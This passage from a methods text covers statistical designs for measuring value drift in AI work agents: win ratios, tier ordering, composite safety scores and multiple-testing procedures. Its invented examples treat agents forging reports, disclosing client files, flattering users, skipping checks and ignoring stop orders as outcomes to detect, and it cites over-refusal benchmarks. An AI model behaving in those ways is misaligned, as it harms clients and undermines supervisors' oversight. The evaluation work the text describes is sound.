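2. In each pair, check for grave violations, such as a forged report or a disclosed client file. If only one agent committed one, the other agent wins and the comparison ends.
3. If the pair is still tied, count lesser breaches, such as skipped checks. The agent with fewer wins.
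4. If it is tied again, compare the changes in resistance to flattery. An agent wins if its change is better by at least 5 points. Otherwise the pair is a tie.
5. Divide the number of pairs that work agents won by the number they lost.

A win ratio below 1 means that work agents did worse. The net benefit, or win difference, is the percentage of pairs won minus the percentage lost. Each history appears in 40 pairs, so the experimenters have to calculate the standard error from the 80 histories, not the 1,600 pairs.

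Suppose the results are as follows for every 100 pairs:

| Tier | Work agent wins | Work agent loses | Pairs still tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave violations | 6 | 14 | 80 |
| Lesser breaches | 14 | 16 | 50 |
| Resistance to flattery | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Total | 46 | 44 | 10 |

The win ratio is 46/44, or 1.05, so work agents appear to have done very slightly better. But on grave violations, they lost more than twice as many pairs as they won. The net benefit by tier is −8, −2 and +12 percentage points, so the gain on flattery outweighs the harm in the two tiers above it.

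This can happen because the ranking determines only which outcome the experimenters look at first. A win on flattery adds as much to the total as a win on forged reports. Grave violations are rare, so most pairs tie on them and are compared on the lower tiers.

The harm in the top tier is also less certain than it looks from the figures of 14 and 6. The experimenters would get roughly those figures if 6 of the 40 work agents and 3 of the 40 neutral agents committed a grave violation. A difference that small would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.5, Fisher's exact test). The experimenters couldn't claim to have shown harm, but they also couldn't use the overall ratio of 1.05 to reassure a client.

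### Criticism and defence of the method

TRILUMINATE, a trial with 350 patients, produced a pattern much like the invented one. It compared a device that repairs a leaking heart valve with drug treatment alone. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, give the number of pairs won and lost by patients with the device:

| Tier | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
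| Death or valve surgery | 2,884 | 2,644 |
| Hospitalisation for heart failure | 1,948 | 2,871 |
| Quality of life up by at least 15 points | 6,516 | 2,128 |
| Total | 11,348 | 7,643 |

The win ratio was 1.48 and statistically significant, although patients with the device did worse on hospitalisation. The favourable result came from a quality-of-life questionnaire, and the patients who filled it in knew whether they had received the device. Quality of life matters, and the improvement may be real, but a reader who saw only the ratio might think that the device kept people alive or out of hospital.

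Ajufo and colleagues also object that the win ratio ignores ties. If 90 of 100 pairs tie and the other 10 split 6 to 4, the win ratio is still 1.5. They prefer the win odds, which give half of the ties to each side and are 1.28 for TRILUMINATE. Pocock and colleagues consider the win odds hard to interpret and recommend reporting the win difference alongside the win ratio. In the example above, the win difference is only 2 percentage points.

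*Interpretational Challenges of the Win Ratio in Analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the win ratio depends on how much scores vary as well as on how far they shift, which better reporting can't fix. If two groups differ by 1 point on average, the win ratio is 3.17 when the standard deviation is 1 and 1.76 when it is 2. A noisier judge model would therefore make the same drift look smaller. Standardised averages have the same weakness.

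Win ratio comparisons can also be circular. Thomsen and colleagues give an example of three treatments, with outcomes of 2, 4 and 9 for A, 1, 6 and 8 for B, and 3, 5 and 7 for C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win ratio of 1.25. An experimenter comparing three memory designs this way might find that none ranks first.

Their advice to avoid combining components of vastly different severity is harder for defenders of the method to accept, because differences in severity are the reason for having a hierarchy. Pocock and colleagues reply in effect that the alternatives are worse, since an ordinary composite treats all its events as equal and experts have seldom agreed on numerical weights. In PARTNER, where the new valve reduced both deaths and hospitalisations, the win ratio counted every death and was 1.87. Survival accounted for 18.6 percentage points of the 26.8-point win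 difference.

They also criticise some uses of their own method. DAPA-MI tested the drug dapagliflozin after heart attacks. So few patients died or were hospitalised that the researchers replaced the primary outcome during the trial with a hierarchy of seven components, ending with weight loss. The win ratio was 1.34 and highly significant, but weight loss, an already known effect of the drug, contributed more to it than any other component. The drug showed no effect on the original outcome. Experimenters who study agents will also be tempted to add minor components, because grave violations are rare and a questionnaire about flattery always produces data.

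Both critics and defenders of the win ratio want results reported for each tier. The win ratio is a reasonable way to test whether two arms differ under a stated set of priorities, but a poor measure of how much agents have drifted. When results conflict across tiers, the results for each tier matter more than the combined result.

### The order of the tiers

Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, show how much the order of outcomes can affect the result. They reanalysed ACTG 175, an HIV trial, using two immune cell counts, CD4 and CD8. With CD4 first, the net benefit of adding a second drug was between 9 and 16 percentage points, depending on how large a difference counted as a win. With CD8 first, it was between −2 and −4 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

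The position of a finely graded score in the hierarchy matters most, because two patients or agents rarely tie on it. In a simulated trial by Li and colleagues, hospitalisation decided 32% of pairs when it came second, after death. When a quality-of-life score with a low threshold for a win came second instead, it decided 67% of pairs and left 4% for hospitalisation, and the net benefit changed from +8 to −9 points. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (2025) likewise found that continuous outcomes at the top of a hierarchy tend to largely determine the overall result.

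All five scores in the running example are of this kind. If the experimenters put the change in honesty first and required no minimum difference, almost no pair would reach the second tier, so the experiment would in effect have a single primary outcome. With a minimum difference of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10, about 28% of pairs would reach the second tier. It is better to reserve the top tiers for violations that an agent either commits or doesn't.

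A softer boundary between tiers is also possible. Li (2026), in *A Continuous-Weighted Win Ratio for Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, gives the next tier a weight that shrinks as the difference d in the current one grows. One version is

w = exp(−d²/2τ²),

where τ sets how quickly the weight falls. With τ = 5, two agents that differ by 3 points in honesty would get 84% of their result from the next tier, while two that differ by 10 points would get 14%. In Li's simulations, relaxing the hierarchy could raise power when the effect was mainly in a lower tier, but could reduce it when the effect was at the top. The experimenters would also have one more number to justify.

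### Who sets the priorities

Medical researchers who rank the outcomes in a composite often don't explain the order they chose. Ehrenzeller, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Clinical Trials Using a Hierarchical Composite Primary End Point*, reviewed 92 trials. In 60 of the 73 for which they had more than a registry entry, the researchers gave no information on how they had chosen the order.

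Some researchers ask a panel to rank the outcomes. For the LANDMARK trial of heart valves, ten physicians ranked four events by the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds. According to *Win ratio analysis for the 1-year composite endpoint* (2026), they did this after the 30-day results were published but before anyone analysed the one-year results. It would have been safer to settle the order before any results were known.

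Experts may also value outcomes differently from the people who live with them. In *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct* (2026), a win ratio analysis of a stroke trial, the investigators ranked longer survival above the ability to function. They accept that some patients and families would not want a longer life with severe disability, and call for people with experience of the condition to help design future hierarchies. *Who Should Decide the Outcome for a Clinical Trial?* takes its weights from a survey of the groups involved. A survey can delay a trial, but later studies with similar outcomes can reuse the weights.

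For office agents, the people to ask are the clients whose data the agents hold, the supervisors who rely on their reports, and the users who take their advice. The experimenters could show them pairs of incidents, such as a disclosed file and an ignored order to stop, and ask which is worse and by how much. Asking about specific incidents is better than asking whether privacy matters more than honesty, because a trivial breach of privacy is less serious than a forged account. The experimenters can also base their reasons on facts that others can check, such as whether anyone can undo the damage, how many people it affects and whether the victim would ever find out.

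The groups may still disagree. Mou, Hummel and Huang (2025), in *Integrating Prioritized and Non-Prioritized Structures in Win Statistics*, point out that a strict order may not suit outcomes of comparable importance. One response is to average the results over several orders, but Li, Fan and Yang object that an average can conceal a conflict. For example, if one order gives a net benefit of +8 points and another gives −2, the average is positive even though the second result favours the control.

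One proposal is to list every acceptable order and threshold in advance and report the smallest net benefit among them. Researchers may claim a benefit only if the result is significant under every rule on the list. They don't have to divide alpha between the rules, because a false claim would require every test to succeed, including at least one whose null hypothesis is true. This requirement reduces power somewhat. In one simulation with a strong benefit under all six rules and 150 patients per arm, requiring significance under every rule detected the benefit 62% of the time, compared with 73% for a single rule.

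The approach suits a company that wants to claim that work experience improves its agents. In an experiment designed to find harm, it would be too lenient on the agents, because a single order that put flattery first could prevent the experimenters from reporting drift. They would do better to count harm under any acceptable order as a finding, and to divide alpha between the orders because each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

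## Whether existing composite scores measure one thing

Averaging several values into one score assumes that they rise and fall together. Researchers have now published several composite scores for agent behaviour and model safety that can be used to test this assumption.

### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, the composite that comes closest to an overall drift score. The index has 12 components in four groups. Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, and the index is a weighted average of the four group means.

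| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs, similarity of reasoning steps, calibration of confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents call, in what order, with what settings |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement, messages needed per handoff, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

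The first 20 interactions of each workflow serve as the baseline, and Rath recalculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions.

The index counts changes in output length and choice of tools, which are not values. An agent would lose points if it switched to a faster tool or shortened its reports because its supervisor preferred them that way. An agent that had lied to clients since its first day could keep a nearly perfect score as long as it lied consistently. The index may help an engineer decide when to inspect a system, but a low score doesn't show that the agent's values have changed.

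Rath's study simulates 847 workflows in three business settings, with parameters meant to imitate GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. Over 500 simulated interactions, every group of components fell by between 45% and 46%. Because the simulation's designer determines how closely the components move together, these similar declines are not good support for combining them.

The paper also uses several cut-offs. It detects drift when the score is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows, but it uses 0.85 for its finding that drift appears after a median of 73 interactions. To classify drift into types, it uses cases that stayed below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions. A system that starts at 0.94 and loses 0.08 points every 50 interactions, the early rate of decline in the simulations, would cross 0.85 after about 56 interactions, 0.75 after 119 and 0.70 after 150. The choice of cut-off alone can therefore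 change the measured onset of drift by a factor of almost three.

To estimate the damage that drift does, Rath compares systems scoring below 0.70 with systems scoring above 0.85. The low scorers needed 0.98 human interventions per task and the high scorers 0.31. But human intervention is one of the index's 12 components, so systems that need more help are more likely to fall in the low group. Even if the 12 components were unrelated and varied equally, the lowest and highest thirds of systems would differ by about half a standard deviation on human intervention because of its weight in the index. The comparisons of token use and of conflicts between agents have a similar problem, since the index already includes output length and agreement. Task success, which fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, is not a component, so that comparison is less circular. Testing whether the index predicts human intervention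 would require removing that component first or counting the interventions in later sessions.

### A refusal score that works against itself

Real models provide a better test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models the probability that a test-taker m passes question j as

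P = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The logistic function σ turns the result into a probability. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then compared these abilities across the 134 models with complete scores.

A composite could average HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, since a higher score is better on each. The first two reward refusing harmful requests, and the third rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, but OR-Bench-Hard correlated with them at −0.67 and −0.77. The mean of the three correlations is −0.18.

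The average of three standardised scores has variance (1 + 2ρ)/3, where ρ is the mean correlation between pairs of scores. With ρ = −0.18 the variance is 0.21, compared with 0.33 for three uncorrelated scores, so averaging cancels out much of what distinguishes the models.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that a higher score meant more refusals on all three benchmarks. The mean correlation rose to 0.78, and by the same formula the variance rises to 0.85. The composite also became easier to estimate from a short test. A ranking of models based on 25 selected questions correlated with the full ranking at 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after.

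The reversal fixes the arithmetic, but the new composite measures how strict a model is. A higher score is no longer better, because a strict model refuses more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. A company that wants its agents to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones still needs both scores.

The running example could have the same problem. Suppose work makes agents generally more compliant. They would do worse when a colleague urges them to skip a check or a friendly user wants praise, but better when a supervisor tells them to stop and undo their work. An average of the five values would count some of this change as a loss and some as a gain.

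The eight benchmarks do not all measure one thing, whichever of them are reverse-scored. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models, while three factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was only 0.01. The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three, since some statistical criteria favoured two. Many of the 192 models are closely related (36 come from Alibaba), so they provide less information than 192 unrelated models would.

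### Opposite movements behind a stable average

A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for example by giving it tools or splitting a task among several copies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change the results of safety benchmarks. The preregistered study covers six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and its October 2026 version analyses 60,112 scored evaluations.

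Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. With ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once. With map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of safe answers compared with direct questioning.

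| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusing only harmful requests (XSTest/OR-Bench) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as negligible, and the pooled effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both fall within that margin. For the multi-agent scaffold, the pooled effect is a loss of 0.8 points, which combines a large loss on social bias with gains on truthfulness and sycophancy. This figure also depends on how many questions each benchmark contributes. Without the bias questions, it would be a gain of about 2.3 points.

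Pooling across models hides even larger changes. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by less than half a point. But the share of questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share on the same questions rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Averaging these two models would show an improvement of 1 point.

An exploratory analysis suggests one reason for the difference. When models split a question into parts, they sometimes copied the user's politics or opinions into them. Opus did this on about half the questions and Llama on about a quarter, and both sided with the user much more often when they did. Gringras did not assign this copying at random, so it may not be the cause.

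Components can also fall together for reasons unrelated to safety. The map-reduce losses are concentrated in two multiple-choice tests, BBQ and TruthfulQA, and the copies working on parts of a question usually didn't see the answer options. When Gringras gave every copy the options, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses on a sample of these questions, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. A researcher who saw bias and truthfulness scores drop together might conclude that they reflect the same underlying value, even though they dropped together partly because both tests are multiple-choice.

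The scoring rule can also change the findings. An earlier version of the paper used keywords to identify refusals, while the current one uses a language model as judge, as the preregistration had specified. The two methods agreed poorly (κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings that Gringras checked. In one, a measure of how DeepSeek V3.2 handled borderline requests fell by 14.2 points with keywords but rose by 3.6 points with the judge. The treatment of unreadable answers can also reverse a result. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when the analysis excluded them.

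### A reliability of 0.251

Gringras also estimated how reliably an average of the four benchmarks distinguishes one model from another. The measure is the generalizability coefficient,

G = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_error),

where σ²_model is the variance of the models' true overall scores. The error term covers whatever would change the models' relative positions if a researcher picked different benchmarks or scaffolds. A hard benchmark that lowers every model's score equally adds nothing to it. A benchmark on which the usual leader comes last adds a lot. With a G of 1, any similar set of tests would rank the models in the same way, and with a G of 0, the ranking would be an accident of the tests chosen.

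The estimated G was 0.251. The variance between models was about 0.00069, which gives a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Together, these figures imply an error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so the error from test selection is larger than the differences between models that the composite is supposed to measure.

That would be strong evidence against the composite if the estimate were precise, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the composite could be anything from worthless to very good. The estimate rests on five models, because the study had no valid sycophancy scores for Gemini. Gringras calculated the interval by drawing five models at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculating G for each draw. An average draw contains only 3.4 different models, so G varies widely depending on which models are drawn. Other versions of the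 analysis gave estimates of 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and 0 on the data before exclusions.

Gringras concludes that a single composite score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model, and proposes a scorecard that reports each benchmark and scaffold separately. This is right in that the burden of proof is on people who rely on a composite to show that it is reliable. But the study's coefficient of 0.251 doesn't show that safety composites are unreliable. Testing more models would narrow the interval, and adding tests should raise the coefficient, to a projected 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds.

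G also depends on what the composite is meant to represent. Gringras treats the four benchmarks as a sample of all the safety tests someone might have used. Experimenters who care only about the five values they named would not count differences between those values as error, so they would get a higher G from the same data.

### Values questionnaires

The items in a questionnaire about one value should agree more closely than benchmarks on different topics. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, had 44 models rate how similar various replies to everyday questions were to their own thoughts. The researchers linked the replies to ten basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as benevolence, security and power. They measured the consistency of each scale with Cronbach's alpha. For standardised items it is

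α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Alpha ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, above the conventional minimum of 0.70.

These are good results, although alpha rises with the length of a scale. With 50 items, an average correlation of 0.06 between items gives an alpha of 0.76. The results also support ten separate scales rather than one overall score. Han and colleagues subtract each model's average rating from its value scores, which turns them into relative priorities. A model can then score higher on one value only by scoring lower on others, so an average of all ten would carry almost no information.

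A value profile should also be similar across different kinds of test. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) gave 35 model configurations the same 5,144 situations in three forms. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses, and wrote their own answers. The median correlation between the resulting rankings of the ten values was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and written answers, and 0.43 for ratings and written answers. A standard human values questionnaire barely correlated with the written answers (0.04), although that comparison covered only 14 configurations.

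No configuration met the study's conditions for claiming one value profile across all three forms, because too much data was missing. The main scoring method found no values in almost half the written answers. The profiles may match better than the study could establish.

Chetvergov and colleagues also scored the written answers with four other methods. The methods often scored individual texts differently, but they produced almost identical rankings of the models on an exploratory index of consistency, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The researchers warn against treating this as validation. The index includes the same ratings and choices whichever method scores the texts, so the rankings would be similar even if some methods were poor.

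### Ranking models and detecting change in one agent

Most of this evidence concerns differences between models. A drift experiment needs a score that responds when one agent changes, and a score can do that without distinguishing between models, or the reverse. In the running example, all 80 histories start from the same model with an empty memory, so they have no lasting differences to rank and G would be close to zero on the first day. The same score could still detect a 10-point fall in the work arm.

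A score can also rank agents well and measure change badly. If its reliability is R at both the first and last tests, and scores at the two tests correlate at r, the reliability of the change is

(R − r) / (1 − r),

assuming that the scores are equally spread at both times and their errors are independent. With R = 0.90 and r = 0.85, the result is 0.33. Most of the variation in change scores would then be noise, even though each test on its own ranks the agents reliably.

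Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how sensitive the score is to changes within a model by telling models to be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied to every HarmBench question, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 on the θ scale. When it applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase, the rise was between 0.24 and 0.35. A separate check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, flagged 90% of the changes limited to one category and 97% of those tied to a trigger phrase, at a false alarm rate of 10%. Work experience might likewise change an agent's behaviour only towards one client or on one kind of task, and an overall score would then barely change.

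Two models can have the same total score but answer many questions differently. Among 8,911 pairs of models, 41 pairs were so close in ability that a 40-question test could not distinguish them on any benchmark, yet these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 out of about 5,000 questions. One hosted model disagreed with its own results from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions. The researchers conclude that the service had changed, because their resampling predicted only 2.0% disagreement. However, hosted models typically disagreed with themselves on about 25% of TruthfulQA questions in repeated tests, which weakens that conclusion.

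A scale can be consistent across models and still miss a change in one of them. When Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11 points, while its security score rose by 1.08. They think GPT-4o has a shallow understanding of benevolence. Its benevolence score may also have had little room to rise, because most of the models they tested already gave benevolence a high priority. In a drift experiment, the same pattern would look like a change in the wrong value.

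Experimenters can check a composite on their own agents before they rely on it. They can copy an agent, add memories that should make it less honest, and see whether the composite falls. They can also run a pilot to test whether work moves the five values in the same direction, which they can't learn from correlations between different models. A pilot with 40 histories per arm would estimate the shift in each value with a margin of error of about 0.44 standard deviations, so they would see a sharp conflict between values but could miss a mild one. If the directions remain unclear, they would do better to make one value the primary outcome and test the others separately.

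## Testing secondary value dimensions in a fixed order and through gates

Suppose the experimenters in the running example make rule-keeping the primary outcome and the other four values secondary outcomes. If honesty or privacy also fell, they will want to report it, but each further claim adds another chance of a false alarm. Before the data arrive, they need to write a rule for which values they may test and how strict each test must be. Statisticians have devised many such rules, which can permit quite different claims from the same results.

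One set of invented p-values can be used to compare these procedures. The table lists the five value dimensions in the order the experimenters planned to test them. Scores on all five fell further in the work arm than in the neutral arm.

| Planned place | Value dimension | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary) | Rule-keeping | 0.012 |
| 2 | Honesty | 0.030 |
| 3 | Privacy | 0.071 |
| 4 | Acceptance of correction | 0.004 |
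| 5 | Resistance to flattery | 0.20 |

### The fixed-sequence test

In a fixed-sequence test, the experimenters test the values in the planned order, each at the full alpha of 0.05. They stop at the first test that doesn't reject its null hypothesis, and they can't claim a change in any later value, however small its p-value. Here they reject the null hypotheses for rule-keeping and honesty but not for privacy, so they stop there. They can't claim a change in acceptance of correction, although its p-value is the smallest of the five.

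Five tests at 0.05 without any correction may look too generous, but a short proof shows that the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%:

1. If none of the five null hypotheses is true, a false rejection is impossible. Otherwise, let H_u be the first true one in the planned order.
2. To reject any true null hypothesis, the experimenters have to reject H_u itself or get past it to a later one, and they can get past it only by rejecting it.
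3. A false rejection therefore requires the p-value of H_u to be 0.05 or less.
4. Because H_u is true, this happens with probability at most 0.05.

In symbols, if V is the number of false rejections and p_u is the p-value of H_u,

P(V > 0) ≤ P(p_u ≤ α) ≤ α.

The argument uses only one p-value, so it holds however the five scores are correlated. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing*, credit the result to a 1995 paper by Maurer and colleagues, and start one of their own proofs from the first true null hypothesis.

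The proof requires the order to be independent of the results. Suppose there were no real effects and the experimenters sorted the values by p-value, starting with the smallest. They would then make a false claim whenever any of the five p-values fell below 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of this would be 23%, the same error rate they were trying to avoid.

A fixed sequence gives experimenters a low chance of detecting changes in values late in the order. Suppose work changes all five values, the tests are independent, and each would have 80% power on its own. The experimenters detect the change in the first value 80% of the time, in the second 64%, in the third 51% and in the fourth 41%. They reach the fifth test and detect a change only 33% of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Positive correlation between the tests would raise the figures after the first, because an experiment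 that detects one change would then be more likely to detect the others.

### Bonferroni, Holm and related methods

The Bonferroni method does not depend on the order of the tests. It gives each of the five tests a threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01. Only acceptance of correction passes, and rule-keeping narrowly fails with a p-value of 0.012. To keep 80% power at this stricter threshold, the experimenters would need about 60 histories per arm instead of 40.

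The shares of alpha don't have to be equal. *What usage and what hierarchical order for secondary endpoints?* (Laporte, Diviné and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial of the cancer drug bevacizumab that tested overall survival at 0.046 and survival without tumour growth at 0.004.

Holm's procedure has more power than Bonferroni's and controls the familywise error rate at the same level. The experimenters sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with α/5, the next with α/4, then α/3, α/2 and α, stopping at the first failure. Acceptance of correction passes (p = 0.004, threshold 0.01), and so does rule-keeping (p = 0.012, threshold 0.0125). Honesty fails (p = 0.030, threshold 0.0167), so testing stops with two null hypotheses rejected.

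Holm's procedure orders hypotheses by p-value, which would invalidate a fixed-sequence test, but its thresholds correct for this. Suppose k of the null hypotheses are true. Until the experimenters make a false rejection, all k remain, so the threshold is at most α/k. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the k to have a p-value of α/k or less, and the probability of that is at most k × α/k = α.

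*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) generalises this reasoning to other step-by-step procedures, which are valid under two conditions. First, when the experimenters have rejected every false null hypothesis and no true one, their chance of a false rejection at the next step must be at most alpha. Second, rejecting another hypothesis must never make the remaining tests stricter.

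Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. Once a p-value meets its threshold, the procedure rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. It gives the same two rejections here but can reject more in other cases. In an experiment with only two outcomes, each with p = 0.04, Hochberg's procedure would reject both null hypotheses, while Holm's would reject neither. The FDA warns that Hochberg's procedure can exceed the intended error rate when tests are negatively correlated, as scores for rule-keeping and privacy could well be. Holm's procedure is the safer choice for drift experiments because it needs no assumption about correlation.

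When scores are positively correlated, resampling can give a less strict threshold than Bonferroni's. The experimenters shuffle the arm labels as described earlier and record the smallest of the five p-values after each shuffle. They set the threshold at the value that only 5% of these minima fall below. It would be about 0.01 for independent scores and 0.05 for scores that always moved together. The FDA cautions that the error rate can rise if the data are distributed differently in the two groups, for example if work makes agents' scores more varied without changing their average.

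The table compares three methods in the scenario with five real changes and 80% power for each test alone.

| | Chance of finding each change | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 80%, 64%, 51%, 41%, 33% | 2.7 |
| Bonferroni | 59% for each | 2.9 |
| Holm | 70% for each | 3.5 |

So the fixed sequence detects the fewest changes on average, even though it uses the most generous threshold. It makes sense when the experimenters care much more about the first value than about the rest.

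### The fallback method

A fixed sequence gives all the alpha to the first value. The fallback method also follows a planned order, but it divides alpha among the values so that testing can continue after a failure. The experimenters test each value at its own share of alpha. If they rejected the null hypothesis for the previous value, they add the full level at which they tested it.

Suppose they give 0.03 to rule-keeping and 0.005 to each of the other four:

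- Rule-keeping passes, at 0.012 against 0.03, and hands on its 0.03.
- Honesty passes, at 0.030 against 0.035, and hands on 0.035.
- Privacy fails, at 0.071 against 0.04, and hands on nothing.
- Acceptance of correction has only its own 0.005, which is enough for a p-value of 0.004.
- Flattery fails, at 0.20 against 0.01.

The experimenters can now claim three changes, including the strong result that the fixed sequence left out. But the outcome depends on the shares. With 0.02 for rule-keeping and 0.0075 for each of the others, honesty would be tested at a level of 0.0275 and fail. Experimenters who have already seen the p-values can easily pick shares that suit them, so the shares should be set in the plan along with the order.

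The reserve also costs something. If a test of rule-keeping at 0.05 has 80% power, at 0.03 it has about 74%.

### Serial and parallel gates

Gatekeeping procedures apply the same idea to groups of outcomes, which statisticians call families. Qiu, Yu and Guo (2026) distinguish two main kinds in *A Graphical Framework for Testing Hierarchically Structured Hypothesis Families*. With a serial gate, experimenters may test a family only if they have rejected every hypothesis in the families before it. With a parallel gate, one rejection in the preceding family is enough.

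In the simplest serial design, rule-keeping is the gate and the other four values form the second family. Rule-keeping is significant at 0.05, so the second family can be tested at the full 0.05. Under Holm's procedure, the p-value for acceptance of correction is below its threshold of 0.0125, but the p-value for honesty is above its threshold of 0.0167. The experimenters can therefore claim changes in rule-keeping and acceptance of correction, the same two as with Holm alone. If the first family contained several values that all had to change (co-primary outcomes), a nonsignificant result for any of them would prevent the second family from being tested.

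A parallel gate needs more care with alpha. Suppose the first family contains rule-keeping and honesty, and work changes only rule-keeping. Under ordinary Holm, rejecting the null hypothesis for rule-keeping would let the experimenters test honesty at the full 0.05. If that rejection also opened the gate and they tested the next family at 0.05, they would have two 5% chances of a false claim, or nearly 10% in total if the tests are independent.

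They can avoid this by using Bonferroni in the first family, which tests rule-keeping and honesty at 0.025 each. Rule-keeping passes, so its 0.025 carries over to the second family. Honesty fails with a p-value of 0.030, so its 0.025 is lost. Holm is then applied to the second family at a total level of 0.025. The p-value for acceptance of correction is compared with 0.025/3, or 0.0083, and it passes.

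Truncated Holm lies between the two methods. For a family of m hypotheses, it compares the i-th smallest p-value with

(γ/(m − i + 1) + (1 − γ)/m) α,

where the experimenters choose γ between 0 and 1 in advance. With γ = 0 this is Bonferroni, and with γ = 1 it is Holm. As long as γ is below 1, a partial success leaves some alpha for the next family.

With two hypotheses and γ = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.0375. Rule-keeping passes the first, and honesty, at 0.030, now passes the second. Because both pass, the full 0.05 goes to the second family, where acceptance of correction passes easily and privacy fails, so the experimenters can make three claims. If honesty had failed, only 0.0125 would have gone to the second family, compared with 0.025 under Bonferroni. A higher γ therefore makes the first family easier to pass but leaves a smaller share for the second when the first only partly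 succeeds.

Experimenters can also give the second family some alpha from the start. Qiu, Guo and Sarkar (2026), in *A Family-Level Graphical Gatekeeping Procedure with Iterative Retesting*, describe a design that assigns 0.04 to two primary outcomes and 0.01 to two secondary ones. A significant secondary result then raises the alpha for retesting the primary outcomes. They point out that controlling error and respecting a hierarchy are separate requirements. Their design keeps the error rate at 5%, but it also allows a secondary claim when both primary outcomes have failed, which some experimenters will want to rule out.

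The plan also has to say whether an improvement opens the gate to the next test. A two-sided test can reject the null hypothesis because work made agents better at keeping rules, and it would be odd if that result allowed researchers to claim a decline in honesty. Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, run the whole procedure separately in each direction, at a one-sided level of 2.5%. A decline in honesty would then count only if the procedure had first found a decline in rule-keeping.

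### Passing alpha along a graph

A graph can describe nearly all of these procedures. In *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures*, Bretz, Posch and colleagues (2011) draw each hypothesis as a node with its own share of alpha. An arrow from one node to another has a weight, which is the fraction of the first node's alpha that passes to the second when the experimenters reject the first hypothesis. The starting shares sum to at most 0.05, and the weights on the arrows leaving any node sum to at most 1.

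In a fixed sequence, the first node starts with all the alpha, and each arrow to the next node has weight 1. The fallback method has the same arrows, but every node starts with some alpha. In Holm's procedure, all m nodes start with equal shares of alpha, and each has an arrow of weight 1/(m − 1) to every other node (Robertson, Wason and Bretz, 2020, *Graphical approaches for the control of generalized error rates*).

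When the experimenters reject hypothesis j, they remove its node and update the rest. For any remaining hypotheses k and l, the new level and the new weight are

α_l ← α_l + α_j g_jl

g_lk ← (g_lk + g_lj g_jk) / (1 − g_lj g_jl),

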